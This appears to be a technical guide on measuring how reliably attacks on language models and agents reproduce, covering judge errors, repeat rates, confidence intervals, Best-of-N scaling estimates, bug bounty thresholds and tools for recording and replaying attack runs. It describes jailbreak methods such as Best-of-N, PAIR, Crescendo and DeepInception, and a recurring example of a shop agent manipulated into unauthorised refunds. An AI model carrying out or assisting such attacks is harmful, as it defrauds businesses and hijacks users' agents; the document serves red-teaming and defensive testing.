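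Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 replies. A second judge from another developer assessed all 240 and counted 167 as successful attacks. The first judge presumably refused so many of these because they contained the most harmful text. Treating the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. It would also have raised the average phi between searches from 0.620 to 0.685, which would have made the test look more repeatable.

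Formatting errors can also leave a test without verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts, mostly because the judge's replies were so long that they hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. Testers should record a refusal or an unreadable verdict as missing, never as a pass, and send the reply to a second judge or a person.

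Judging the same replies twice can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) compared eight judges on the same 900 replies. One never classified a reply as compliant with a harmful request, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of replies. Counting how often a judge uses each label would expose that fault without human labelling.

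Finding subtler errors requires comparing the judge with other judges or with people. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five recent models judge the same 6,840 attempts. Four of them rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the attempts harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. The study counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five judges agreed. That rule protects against one lenient or strict judge, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

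### Judge noise that looks like unreliable attacks

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that published attack success rates are unstable and too high because researchers count attacks that succeeded only once. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo against five open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and used two versions of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Under their stricter rule, an attack succeeds only if all k verdicts are "harmful". If each verdict is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the attack passes with probability p^k. An attack with p = 0.9 therefore passes a ten-verdict check only about 35% of the time.

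Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The judge's temperature mattered more. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo succeeded on 86% of attempts with the judge at temperature 0 but on 32% at temperature 1.

Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that a higher judge temperature inflates single-verdict success rates by up to 54 points, but in their results they write that it lowers success rates by up to 54 points. The results support the second description, and the 54-point figure is the drop for Crescendo under the ten-verdict rule. A noisy judge is unlikely to return "harmful" ten times in a row, whereas a single noisy verdict can be wrong in either direction.

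Their main results also seem to measure the judge more than the attacks. With the judge at temperature 0, the success rate was identical for one verdict and for ten in every configuration. The target usually ran at temperature 0.5 in these tests, so if it had generated a new reply for each verdict, some replies would have differed and some verdicts would probably have changed. The identical rates suggest that the judge assessed the same reply ten times. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points shows how often Llama Guard's verdict on the same reply changes, not how often an attack fails when someone sends it again.

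The size of the experiment is unclear too. The main text mentions a set of ten prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. Monteuuis and colleagues drew their prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. Nearly all their reported percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 trials (ten prompts with five seeds each). With 50 trials, a success rate of 86% has a confidence interval of about 74% to 93%. With 5,000, the interval would be 85% to 87%. The drop from 86% to 32% is larger than the sampling error in either case, but some of the smaller effects may not be.

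The search results are useful despite these problems. When a search accepted an attack only after ten harmful verdicts, the success rate under the later ten-verdict check was 12 to 30 percentage points higher than when it accepted an attack after one harmful verdict. A tester who wants clear-cut findings can likewise have the judge confirm each apparent success before the search stops.

In a separate experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues measured variation in replies. They sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts ranged from arithmetic to haiku, and no judge checked the replies, so the experiment can't show how often a security verdict would have changed. But it shows that testers need to measure each target separately, even when two models come from the same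 provider.

### Rankings that depend on the judge and the budget

Changing the judge or the budget can alter a result far more than rerunning the same test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge counts a reply as a success if it contains no common refusal phrases. The second is a trained classifier. The third is Qwen3-30B, which scores replies on whether they refuse and on how specific and convincing they are.

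| Test | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes), three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 replies each, Llama 2 only | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two of the judges and last under Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The DeepInception results show that the judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier is more lenient than Qwen3-30B on one attack and harsher on the other.

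The last row comes from sending Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8, with no attack. With one reply per request, all three judges reported a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies per request, their rates ranged from 50% to 100%, and an informal manual review found a rate of about 42%. Extra attempts can raise the success rate this much even when each attempt has little chance of success.

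Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports a success for 1% of safe replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one false success for 63% of goals after 100 attempts. A judge that is accurate enough for single replies may therefore be too inaccurate for a large Best-of-N search. Testers can check for this by reviewing both the replies the search selected as successes and a random sample of all replies.

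Changing the attack budget can also reverse a ranking. In an initial test against Vicuna, an attack that rewrites its own prompts succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The researchers then raised DeepInception's budget from one reply to five and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. They didn't repeat the complete experiment, so the run-to-run variation is unknown, but chance probably doesn't explain changes this large. Cutting the parallel searches removed both starting points and attempts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of losing each.

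*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that changing the number of attempts changes what a success rate measures. When two results conflict, a tester should check that both used the same judge, budget and definition of success before looking for randomness.

### From diagnosis to a confidence interval

A tester who has found the main source of variation can include it in the reported uncertainty. Ordinary confidence intervals for a success rate account only for the choice of goals. The uncertainty from that choice alone can be large. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give an interval of about 42% to 58%, even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

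*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) also accounts for randomness in the search, using a nested bootstrap. The researchers ran PAIR with several attacker models and seeds and tried the resulting attacks on 60 test items. They then simulated 10,000 reruns of the study, each time drawing at random from the completed searches and the test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the success rate. The interval spans the middle 95% of the simulated success rates. It covers only the attacker models in the study, and it needs several real searches for each model because variation between searches can't be estimated from one.

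The diagnosis also helps a tester decide where to spend money. In the shop's example, a perfectly consistent judge would remove only three of the 20 disagreements, so the tester would do better to spend on more replays and more searches. When a tester compares two versions of the agent, using the same goals for both removes much of the noise that comes from some goals being harder than others.

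## Measuring how often a recorded attack works again

The shop tester got a refund in 12 of 40 replays, for an estimated repeat rate of 30%, but another 40 replays would probably give a different count. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

### Estimating the rate

The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If none of the 40 replays had produced a refund, it would run from 0% to 0%, as though 40 failures proved that the attack could never work. The Wilson interval doesn't have this fault. For x successes in n replays, with p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

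[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 refunds in 40 replays, the interval is about 18% to 45%. Halving the width takes about four times as many replays; with 48 refunds in 160, the interval would be 23% to 38%. With no refunds in 40, it would be 0% to 9%. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, resampling the data gave an interval of zero width where an attack never succeeded, so the study also gives an exact upper limit of 3.6%, the limit for 100 failures in 100 trials.

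The interval is valid only if the tester chooses the number of replays in advance. The refund attack succeeds on the first replay 30% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would report a repeat rate of 100%. Each replay also needs a new conversation and a fresh copy of the shop's data, because the agent may answer differently if it has already refunded the order. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a later change of model or a judge that makes mistakes.

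### Success within K attempts and success on every attempt

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, two formulas turn the repeat rate into answers about longer series of attempts:

- At least one success within K attempts: 1 − (1 − p)^K
- Success on all k attempts: p^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the agent resists all K attempts is (1 − p)^K. This matters to an attacker who can try again and to a defender who wants to know how long the agent will hold out. A developer can use the same formula to work out how many replays it takes to see the failure. At a repeat rate of 30%, the developer needs nine replays for at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more refunds. If the true rate is 18%, the bottom of the interval, the developer needs 16.

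Success on all k attempts matters to an attacker who can't risk a single failure, such as a fraudster who needs refunds on five accounts and expects one refusal to alert the staff. It also matters to a developer who wants to demonstrate the fault to colleagues or use one replay as a dependable check. Monteuuis and colleagues applied this formula to repeated verdicts in their all-of-k experiments.

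| Repeat rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | Success on all 5 attempts | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | under 0.001% | 149 |
| 8% | 57% | under 0.001% | 36 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.2% | 9 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3% | 5 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 59% | 2 |

Both formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. If the shop blocks an account after three refused requests, or the agent remembers a customer's previous chats, the attacker's real chances will differ from those in the table.

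The formulas also apply to one attack at a time, so putting an average repeat rate into them gives wrong answers. Suppose one recorded attack always works and another never does. Their average chance of success within five attempts is 50%, but putting their average repeat rate of 50% into the formula gives 97%. A tester with many findings can avoid this error by applying the formula to each one and then averaging the results.

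### Why discovery overstates reliability

Every finding starts with a success, and that success is poor evidence of how often the attack works. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate attacks. Of these, 900 work 2% of the time and 100 work half the time. The tester tries each once:

- The weak candidates produce 900 × 0.02 = 18 findings.
- The strong candidates produce 100 × 0.5 = 50 findings.

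Each of the 68 findings succeeded on its only recorded attempt, but their average repeat rate is (18 × 2% + 50 × 50%) / 68, or about 37%. The target has not changed between discovery and replay. The success rate falls because the tester kept only the attacks that happened to work the first time.

More attempts make the bias worse. If the tester gives every candidate up to ten tries and stops at the first success, nearly all the strong candidates succeed, but so do about 165 of the weak ones. The tester then has about 265 findings with an average repeat rate of 20%. Findings from a search of thousands of attempts therefore need replaying more than findings from a short search.

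Counting only new replays removes this bias, but choosing which findings to report by their replay results can reintroduce it. If a tester has 20 findings that each work 30% of the time and replays each one ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one succeeds six times or more. A tester who picks that finding for the report should replay it again and quote only the new success rate.

### The Best-of-N resampling test

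The best-known measurement is the December 2024 resampling test by Hughes and colleagues. At temperature 1, the attacks worked again an average of 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Among the six models tested with text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were at the extremes, with GPT-4o between them at 24%.

The paper's summary figures for text are inconsistent. One caption gives averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the figures beside it for the six models average 29% and 33%. The introduction gives a repeat rate of about 20%, perhaps as a rough average over all three kinds of input. The figures for individual models are safer to quote, and they show that temperature 0 raised the average only slightly.

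At temperature 0, the attacks split into those that nearly always worked and those that almost never did, so the averages describe hardly any individual attack. A handful of replays at that setting is usually enough to show which group an attack belongs to.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that Best-of-N succeeds by exploiting the system's randomness, not by discovering reliable patterns, but their comparison suggests that the wording still matters. Against GPT-4o, trying 500 random variants of each request succeeded for 56% of requests, about 22 times the share that succeeded when they sent each request 500 times unaltered. Many of the successful variants must have been much more likely to work than the original wording, even if their chance of working was well below one half.

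### Predicting larger budgets from small samples

A tester can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker, so researchers have tried to predict the attack success rate (ASR) over many attempts from the results of fewer. This predicted rate differs from a repeat rate because each attempt in these studies usually involves a new attack as well as a new reply and verdict. The success probability is therefore a property of the goal and the attack method, not of one recorded text.

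Predictions are too low when testers measure each goal's success rate p in a small sample and use 1 − (1 − p)^N to predict the chance of at least one success in N attempts. Suppose attempts on one goal succeed 0.5% of the time. A sample of 100 attempts will contain no successes 61% of the time, and the tester will then predict that the goal is safe however many attempts an attacker makes. In fact, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time.

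Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, proposed a method called SABER that avoids writing off such goals. It estimates how success rates are spread across all the goals together:

1. Make n attempts on every goal and count the successes.
2. Fit a Beta distribution to the counts. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and it describes how the success rate varies from goal to goal.
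3. Predict the ASR at a larger budget N from the ASR already measured at n:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

If attacks succeed on 80% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%, so the predicted ASR is 92%. A larger α means that the unbroken share falls faster. (Feng and colleagues describe the effect of α the other way round in one passage, but their formulas contradict it.)

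A test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two targets and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000. Its predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, under one of the judges, SABER predicted an ASR of 89.4% and the obvious approach predicted 77.2%, while the true ASR was 92.6%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the requests. In three examples, it predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

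SABER models the unbroken share as a power law, so every tenfold increase in the budget divides it by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues had already fitted a similar curve to their own data. From 1,000 attempts, they predicted the text ASR at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that Best-of-N eventually broke most often.

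Later work has found cases that the Beta distribution doesn't fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacks achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and a long tail of others only rarely, with many goals never achieved in 100 attempts. A single Beta distribution can't represent that pattern, and the fit was still poor after the researchers added a separate group of goals with a success rate of zero.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the power law and argues that the exponent corresponding to α grows with the budget. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two variants to more than 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. If so, a tester who assumes a fixed exponent will underestimate what an attacker can do with a large budget.

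Biroli also separates two budgets that other studies combine, the number of variants (N) and the number of times the attacker sends each one (M). If p is the repeat rate of one variant, then

ASR(N, M) = average over requests of 1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N

The inner part, (1 − p)^M, is the chance that a recorded attack fails M times in a row. In Biroli's model, resending a variant a few times helps an attacker about as much as trying the same number of new variants, but the benefit fades with more repeats. Based on the fitted values, it starts to fade at roughly 2 to 15 repeats for the four safety-trained models in the study.

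Biroli fitted the model to attacks with up to 100 variants and compared its predictions with separate runs of 10,000 variants. For two Qwen models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER. The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of them added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do to a hosted product. The main judge also flagged many harmless replies. In a blind human audit, only 14% of the replies it flagged on one model were harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge. Biroli's model still predicted better than SABER when the second judge's verdicts were used.

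Either method is a much better basis for planning a test than assuming that a goal with no success in 100 attempts is safe. A prediction for ten times the measured budget is reasonably well supported, and a tester can check it by running a few goals at that budget. Both methods assume independent attempts, so neither suits a search such as PAIR or Crescendo, in which each attempt builds on the last.

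### Thresholds in bug bounty programmes

The repeat rate can decide whether an outsider's finding counts. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers for the flaws they find, but its staff must reproduce each flaw first. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers cases in which text planted by an attacker, for example on a web page, hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's data. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own content rules, are out of scope. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, all issues reported to the programme must also be consistently reproducible.

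Other companies ask for reproducibility without giving a percentage. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires that a flaw be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product. Researchers must describe the attack and are asked for the conversation's ID, which presumably lets staff look up the attack even if they can't reproduce it. Incomplete reports earn a tenth of the full reward, for example $3,000 instead of $30,000. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it rates severity, so a low repeat rate could reduce a reward without ruling it out.

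Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce. Its programme covers infrastructure and code, while jailbreak reports go to it by email. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, bases payment partly on reproducibility. Its *AI Bug Bounty* rates a flaw as medium severity, worth up to $2,500, if researchers can reproduce it on models from different providers, whereas a flaw that works on a single standard model may earn $500. These criteria measure how widely an attack transfers, not how often it repeats. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* sets pass marks of 70% or 80% for how much prohibited content a single reply contains, so these percentages aren't repeat rates either.

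General guidance is also moving towards rates. OWASP, a security non-profit, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026, with reproducible findings and measurable outcomes among its aims. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, the measures in the manual's reporting phase include ASR, the false-positive rate and pass@k. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so it suits cases where an attacker can retry.

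A percentage threshold means little without a number of attempts, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify that number. Suppose a reviewer tries a reported attack four times and accepts it if it works at least twice. An attack with a true repeat rate of 30% is accepted 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% is rejected 18% of the time. With 20 attempts and at least ten successes required, those error rates fall to 5% and 13%.

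### Should a rare attack be excluded?

*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that a 50% rule would exclude most real findings. It gives the example of an attack that works 8% of the time on an agent that makes a million tool calls a day, which it says would produce 80,000 unauthorised money transfers. That figure assumes that the attacker can reach all million calls and that each can send money. An attacker who reached 1,000 such calls would get about 80 transfers, which is still a serious loss.

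A 50% rule would exclude the shop's finding, because the whole interval of 18% to 45% lies below one half. Yet a customer who opens five chats has an 83% chance of getting the refund, and each failed chat takes only a few minutes. When the attack is text planted on a page, the attacker doesn't need to retry, because every agent that reads the page is another attempt. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack works 2% of the time, about 200 of them are hijacked. When Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate against its browser agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, it wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

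The main argument for a threshold is that reports of rare attacks take a lot of work to check. A reviewer needs about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an attack with a 2% success rate work at least once, and a programme that accepts such reports will also receive many based on a single lucky reply or a judge's mistake. A company can still fix flaws that fall below its payment threshold, and OpenAI considers some reports outside its listed categories case by case.

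These burdens justify asking the researcher for good evidence, but not treating a rare attack as harmless. A high threshold for the repeat rate suits attacks that take a lot of money or effort to attempt, or that a defender is likely to notice and block after the first failure. Where attempts take little of either and go unnoticed, a threshold based on the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts makes more sense. A programme that required a 50% chance of success within ten attempts would accept any attack with a repeat rate of at least 6.7%. Severity can then depend on the harm each success does and how many attempts an attacker could make.

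### What a reproducible report must contain

tianpan.co proposes that every report include the attack input, the model version and configuration, a success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a full record of one success. Twenty attempts are enough for common failures, but an 8% attack would fail all 20 of them 19% of the time. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run programmes on the HackerOne platform, advises them to freeze non-critical updates during testing and to announce any urgent change with a time and version number. Without that information, a researcher and a reviewer may be testing different targets without knowing it.

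For the refund finding, a report that another tester could check would contain at least the following:

- **Target:** the agent's version, the model snapshot, the system prompt, the tools and filters, the settings in use and the dates of the replays.
- **Failure rule:** the tool log shows a refund and the conversation contains no order number. If a model acts as the judge, the report also needs its version and instructions.
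- **Attack:** the six customer messages, exact and in order, sent to the developer privately, with the state of the shop's data at the start.
- **Repeat rate:** 12 refunds in 40 new conversations, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. The report should confirm that the tester fixed the number of replays beforehand and left out the original success, and it should list any missing verdicts.
- **Discovery:** the search method, its budget, the number of attempts it made and how many other findings the tester replayed before choosing this one.
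- **Evidence:** the complete conversation and tool log for at least one success, with the conversation ID if the product provides one.
- **Opportunity:** how often a customer could retry, what each attempt costs and whether the shop would notice the failures.

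## Recording attack runs and replaying them

Testers have to save most of the material for such a report while the search runs. A month later, the shop may have changed the agent's system prompt, order data and model, and nobody will be able to reconstruct what the refund tool returned on the sixth turn.

### What to save

The table lists three levels of record. Each level includes everything in the rows above it.

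| Level | What to save | What the tester can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | The exact text that the target received, with all user messages in order | Whether the same text still causes the failure, and how often |
| Conversation | The target's replies, any exchanges that the search withdrew, and the judge's verdicts, scores and reasons | Whether the verdict was right, where the target gave way, and what a different judge would decide |
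| Full trace | The attacker model's instructions and private history, the name and version of every model, settings and seeds, tool calls and outputs, retrieved documents, the application version, and the starting state of the data | Why the failure happened, what differs between two runs, and whether a change to the code stops it |

Some attack methods encode or scramble a prompt just before sending it, so it is easy to save the wrong text. A tester who keeps only the readable original of a Best-of-N attack can't resend the variant that worked. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit stores both the original prompt and the converted version, with a list of the conversions.

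A saved conversation lets someone check the verdict only if it includes the supporting evidence. For the refund, that evidence is the tool log, since the agent could claim to have issued a refund without calling the tool. Microsoft's Rampart testing library saves the tool calls with each reply. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, keeps them separate from the conversation in its red-teaming reports, according to its *Reading the report*, so a tester who copies only the conversation into a bug report omits the evidence. Strands also keeps a separate list of the exchanges that Crescendo withdrew after a refusal. Without that list, readers can't see how many refusals the search met and may think the attack was easier than it was.

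The full trace helps explain why results change. Suppose the refund attack's repeat rate falls from 30% to 5% in a month. The conversations might show that the agent now requires an order number, but not whether this is due to a new model, a new system prompt or an edited policy page that the agent looked up. The trace should include the text of each retrieved document, because a link may lead to a newer version. It should also record the starting state, such as earlier refunds on the account and anything the agent has stored from previous chats.

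Some tools help testers match runs with the same set-up. PyRIT computes a hash, a short code, from each component's settings, so a different temperature produces a different hash. The hash covers only the settings available to PyRIT, so it stays the same if a provider changes the model behind an undated name. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* shows how to attach tags to a run, and a tester can use these to record the exact version of the application's code.

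Protecting these records is a bigger problem than storing them, because they contain working attacks, harmful replies and sometimes customers' personal data. Disk space is rarely an obstacle. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a recording tool for agents that added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step in the researchers' tests.

Chronicle removes secrets before it writes anything to disk and keeps the structure that tests rely on, but redaction can still destroy evidence. For example, the refund rule depends on whether the conversation contains an order number, so a filter that masked every long number would make the finding impossible to check. Using invented customers in a test copy of the shop avoids most of this problem because the record then contains little to redact.

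Promptfoo's *Command line* lists settings that strip prompts, replies and grading details from saved results. Their stated purpose is to save memory, but they also reduce the amount of harmful text on disk. A team that strips the replies can't grade them later with a better judge. A reasonable compromise is to keep the verdict and a description of the failure in the ordinary bug tracker, and the full text in a restricted store with a deletion date.

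### Replaying a conversation

A tester can replay a single prompt by sending it again, but a conversation is harder to replay because it includes the target's responses, which may differ on the next run.

The simplest method is to send the recorded user messages in order, whatever the target replies. The shop's tester did this in the 40 replays. It works on any product with a message box, but it breaks when the agent asks a question it didn't ask in the original conversation. Suppose the agent originally asked in its third reply why the customer wanted a refund, and the customer gave a reason in the fourth message. In a replay, the agent asks for the customer's email address instead. The recorded message still gives the reason, the agent repeats its question, and the last two messages refer to an offer the agent never made. The agent issues no refund, although a real customer would have typed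 an email address.

A replay that fails this way is weak evidence that the agent resists the attack. The 30% repeat rate is accurate for those six messages, but a customer who adapts may succeed more often. The tester can account for this by noting in each replay whether the recorded messages still fit the agent's replies. If the agent asked a new question in 10 of the 28 failed replays, the attack succeeded in 12 of the 30 replays where the messages still fit, or 40%. The tester should report both rates, since asking for more information may be one way the agent resists.

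Software for resending prompts doesn't necessarily rebuild the conversation. The script in Microsoft's *Resending Prompts Using Memory Labels Example* finds stored prompts by their label and sends each one as a separate attack. On the refund finding, it would open six conversations with one message each. The tester would first have to reassemble the messages into one conversation using the conversation ID and sequence numbers that PyRIT stores. The script also resends the original wording and applies a new encoding, so a tester who wants the exact earlier text needs the converted version.

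The tester can also restore the recorded history and test only the last turn. Many model APIs accept the whole conversation with each request, so the tester can send the first five customer messages with the agent's recorded replies and tool results, add the sixth message, and let the model write only the final reply. PyRIT can copy a stored conversation without its last turn and start an attack from an earlier conversation.

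Restoring the history prevents new questions in the first five turns, but it changes what the test measures. Suppose the agent issues the refund in 28 of 40 restored conversations. That 70% is the chance of a refund once the first five turns have gone as recorded. It doesn't contradict the 30%, which also depends on how the agent answers the earlier messages. The restored replies also come from the old version of the agent, so if a developer's repair makes the agent end the conversation on turn two, a test of turn six alone will miss the improvement.

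A finished product may not allow any of this. The shop's chat window accepts only customer messages, and its server stores the history, so an outside tester can't insert the agent's earlier replies. Pasting the old transcript into one message isn't equivalent, because the agent would receive it all as the customer's words. The tester would need a test interface from the developer. If a product accepts history from the customer's device, attackers can also invent agent replies. Promptfoo includes a test for this kind of manipulated chat history.

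The tester can also resume the attacker model from a saved point. If the conversation is restored to turn three, for example, the attacker model reads the agent's latest reply and writes a new fourth message, so the attack can continue even if the agent has asked about an email address. Resuming requires the attacker model's own history as well as the conversation, because the transcript alone doesn't record which approaches have failed. The attack software in LangWatch's *Module scenario.red_team_agent* stores the two separately. The target receives only ordinary messages, while the private history also contains the attacker model's instructions, the scores and markers for withdrawn turns.

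Some of that history is lost unless the tester chooses to save it. In GOAT, the attacker model reasons about the last reply and picks from seven techniques before it writes each message. According to *Attack strategies*, Strands Agents does not store this reasoning by default.

Resuming the attacker model from a chosen turn counts as regeneration, because the model writes new messages from there on. A success shows that an attacker can still obtain the refund from that point, but it doesn't show that the recorded messages still work. A failure may only mean that the model produced a poor attack this time, so the tester needs several attempts. If the product doesn't allow the conversation history to be restored, the tester can send the recorded messages until they no longer fit the conversation, then switch to the attacker model. The record should then include the turn at which the switch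 happened.

### Replaying an agent's steps with Chronicle

Besides exchanging messages, agents call tools, read data and choose between branches of their own code, and any of these steps may go differently in a new run. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, returns recorded results for some steps and runs the others live.

The developer first marks every model call, tool call and routing decision in the agent's code. Each time the agent reaches a marked step, Chronicle saves an unchangeable record called an envelope. The envelope contains the step's input and output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Chronicle identifies each envelope by the step's name and order, so it can tell the second model call from the third. For a replay, the developer chooses which steps to run live. Every other step returns the output saved in its envelope.

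In the refund case, the envelope for the sixth turn shows that the model called the refund tool without an order number. To test a repaired tool, the developer replays the model's recorded output and runs the new tool live. The tool receives the same call as before and should reject it. One run is enough to check this, even if the model's provider doesn't accept a seed.

Replaying every step can't test this repair, because the refund tool's output also comes from the recording. The new code never runs, and the test finds the old refund again. Full replay can check only the ordinary code between the marked steps.

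Chawla and Koul demonstrated the difference on six recorded failures:

- a refund whose amount came from the order number
- a payment in the wrong currency
- a request to trade about $1,000 of shares that became a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000
- an email to too many people
- a payout to a substituted account
- the deletion of a production file

For each failure, the test was run on the faulty tool, a repaired version and a version with a harmless edit. With the tool running live, the test failed the faulty version and passed the other two in all six cases. When every step came from the recording, it failed all three versions in all six cases, so the result didn't show whether the fault had been repaired.

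They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The tests with live tools detected 51, and the tests that replayed everything detected none. Of the 141 changes that the live-tool tests did not detect, 110 made no difference to how the tool handled the recorded input, and 31 altered only details that the test did not check, such as a status label. None of the 141 allowed the recorded unsafe action. But each recording tests only one input, so a refund tool that rejected a missing order number but accepted an invented one would pass the shop's test.

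Chronicle's full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions of each recorded run, which shows that it returns what it recorded. This is weak evidence about real agents, because fixed code stood in for the models and each agent had only three steps: a model call, a tool call and another model call. The repetitions didn't test Chronicle with a live model or with the loops and retries of a larger agent.

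Chronicle stops with an error if the new code reaches a recorded step more or fewer times than the old code did. It doesn't detect reordered steps if the counts stay the same. A step the developer forgot to mark runs live without warning. Live tools also take real actions, so the refund tool has to work on a test copy of the shop's data.

Replaying recorded model output works for testing repairs to the code around the model. If the developer rewrites the system prompt instead, the recorded output does not reflect the change, so the model has to be run live in repeated conversations.

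### What four red-teaming tools can rerun

Promptfoo, PyRIT, Strands and garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, all save their results, but a rerun doesn't always send the same attacks.

| Tool | What it saves | What it can send again unchanged | What it writes afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | A file of attacks, and separate results | Attacks written in advance | Later turns of adaptive attacks |
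| garak | A report for each run, and a log of successful attempts | Probes with fixed prompts | Attacks from adaptive probes such as TAP |
| PyRIT | A database of messages, scores and settings | Stored prompts and copied conversations | Attacks from adaptive methods such as Crescendo |
| Strands | A suite of goals and strategies, and a report, if the tester saves them | Scripted strategies | Crescendo, GOAT and PAIR attacks |

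In Promptfoo, the command "redteam generate" writes attacks to a file called redteam.yaml, and "redteam eval" sends them to the target. "redteam run" does both, so the attacks always match the latest configuration. It has an option to write new attacks even when it detects no changes, which implies that it otherwise reuses the existing file. A tester who edits the configuration between two runs may therefore be comparing results from different sets of attacks. To test two versions of an agent on the same attacks, a tester can generate the file once, keep a copy and run "redteam eval" on each version.

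Promptfoo's eval command can also repeat each test a set number of times or rerun only the tests that failed earlier. The tester should turn off the cache when measuring a repeat rate. Otherwise Promptfoo may return a stored reply, and 40 apparent replays could contain only one new answer.

Saving an attack file doesn't keep every attack the same between runs. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* describes its static strategies as deterministic transformations that need no attacker model, so their text can stay the same. But Promptfoo can't write Crescendo's later messages before the test starts. To resend a successful conversation, the tester has to copy the messages from the results and add them as a custom test. Promptfoo's retry strategy partly automates keeping old cases by adding earlier failures to a new suite.

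garak writes a new report file for every run. According to NVIDIA's *attempt*, each entry holds the prompt, the probe that produced it, the replies and the scores from the detectors, garak's name for its judges. It records only those probe settings that differ from the defaults, so testers should save the garak version too. They may also need that version to read the file, because NVIDIA's *analyze* warns that the analysis tools expect reports from the same version.

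A garak report is better suited to analysis than to replay. NVIDIA's *Reporting* describes a tool that recalculates confidence intervals from a saved report without contacting the target. The October 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists options for the random seed, the configuration file and the number of replies per prompt, but none for resending the attacks in a report.

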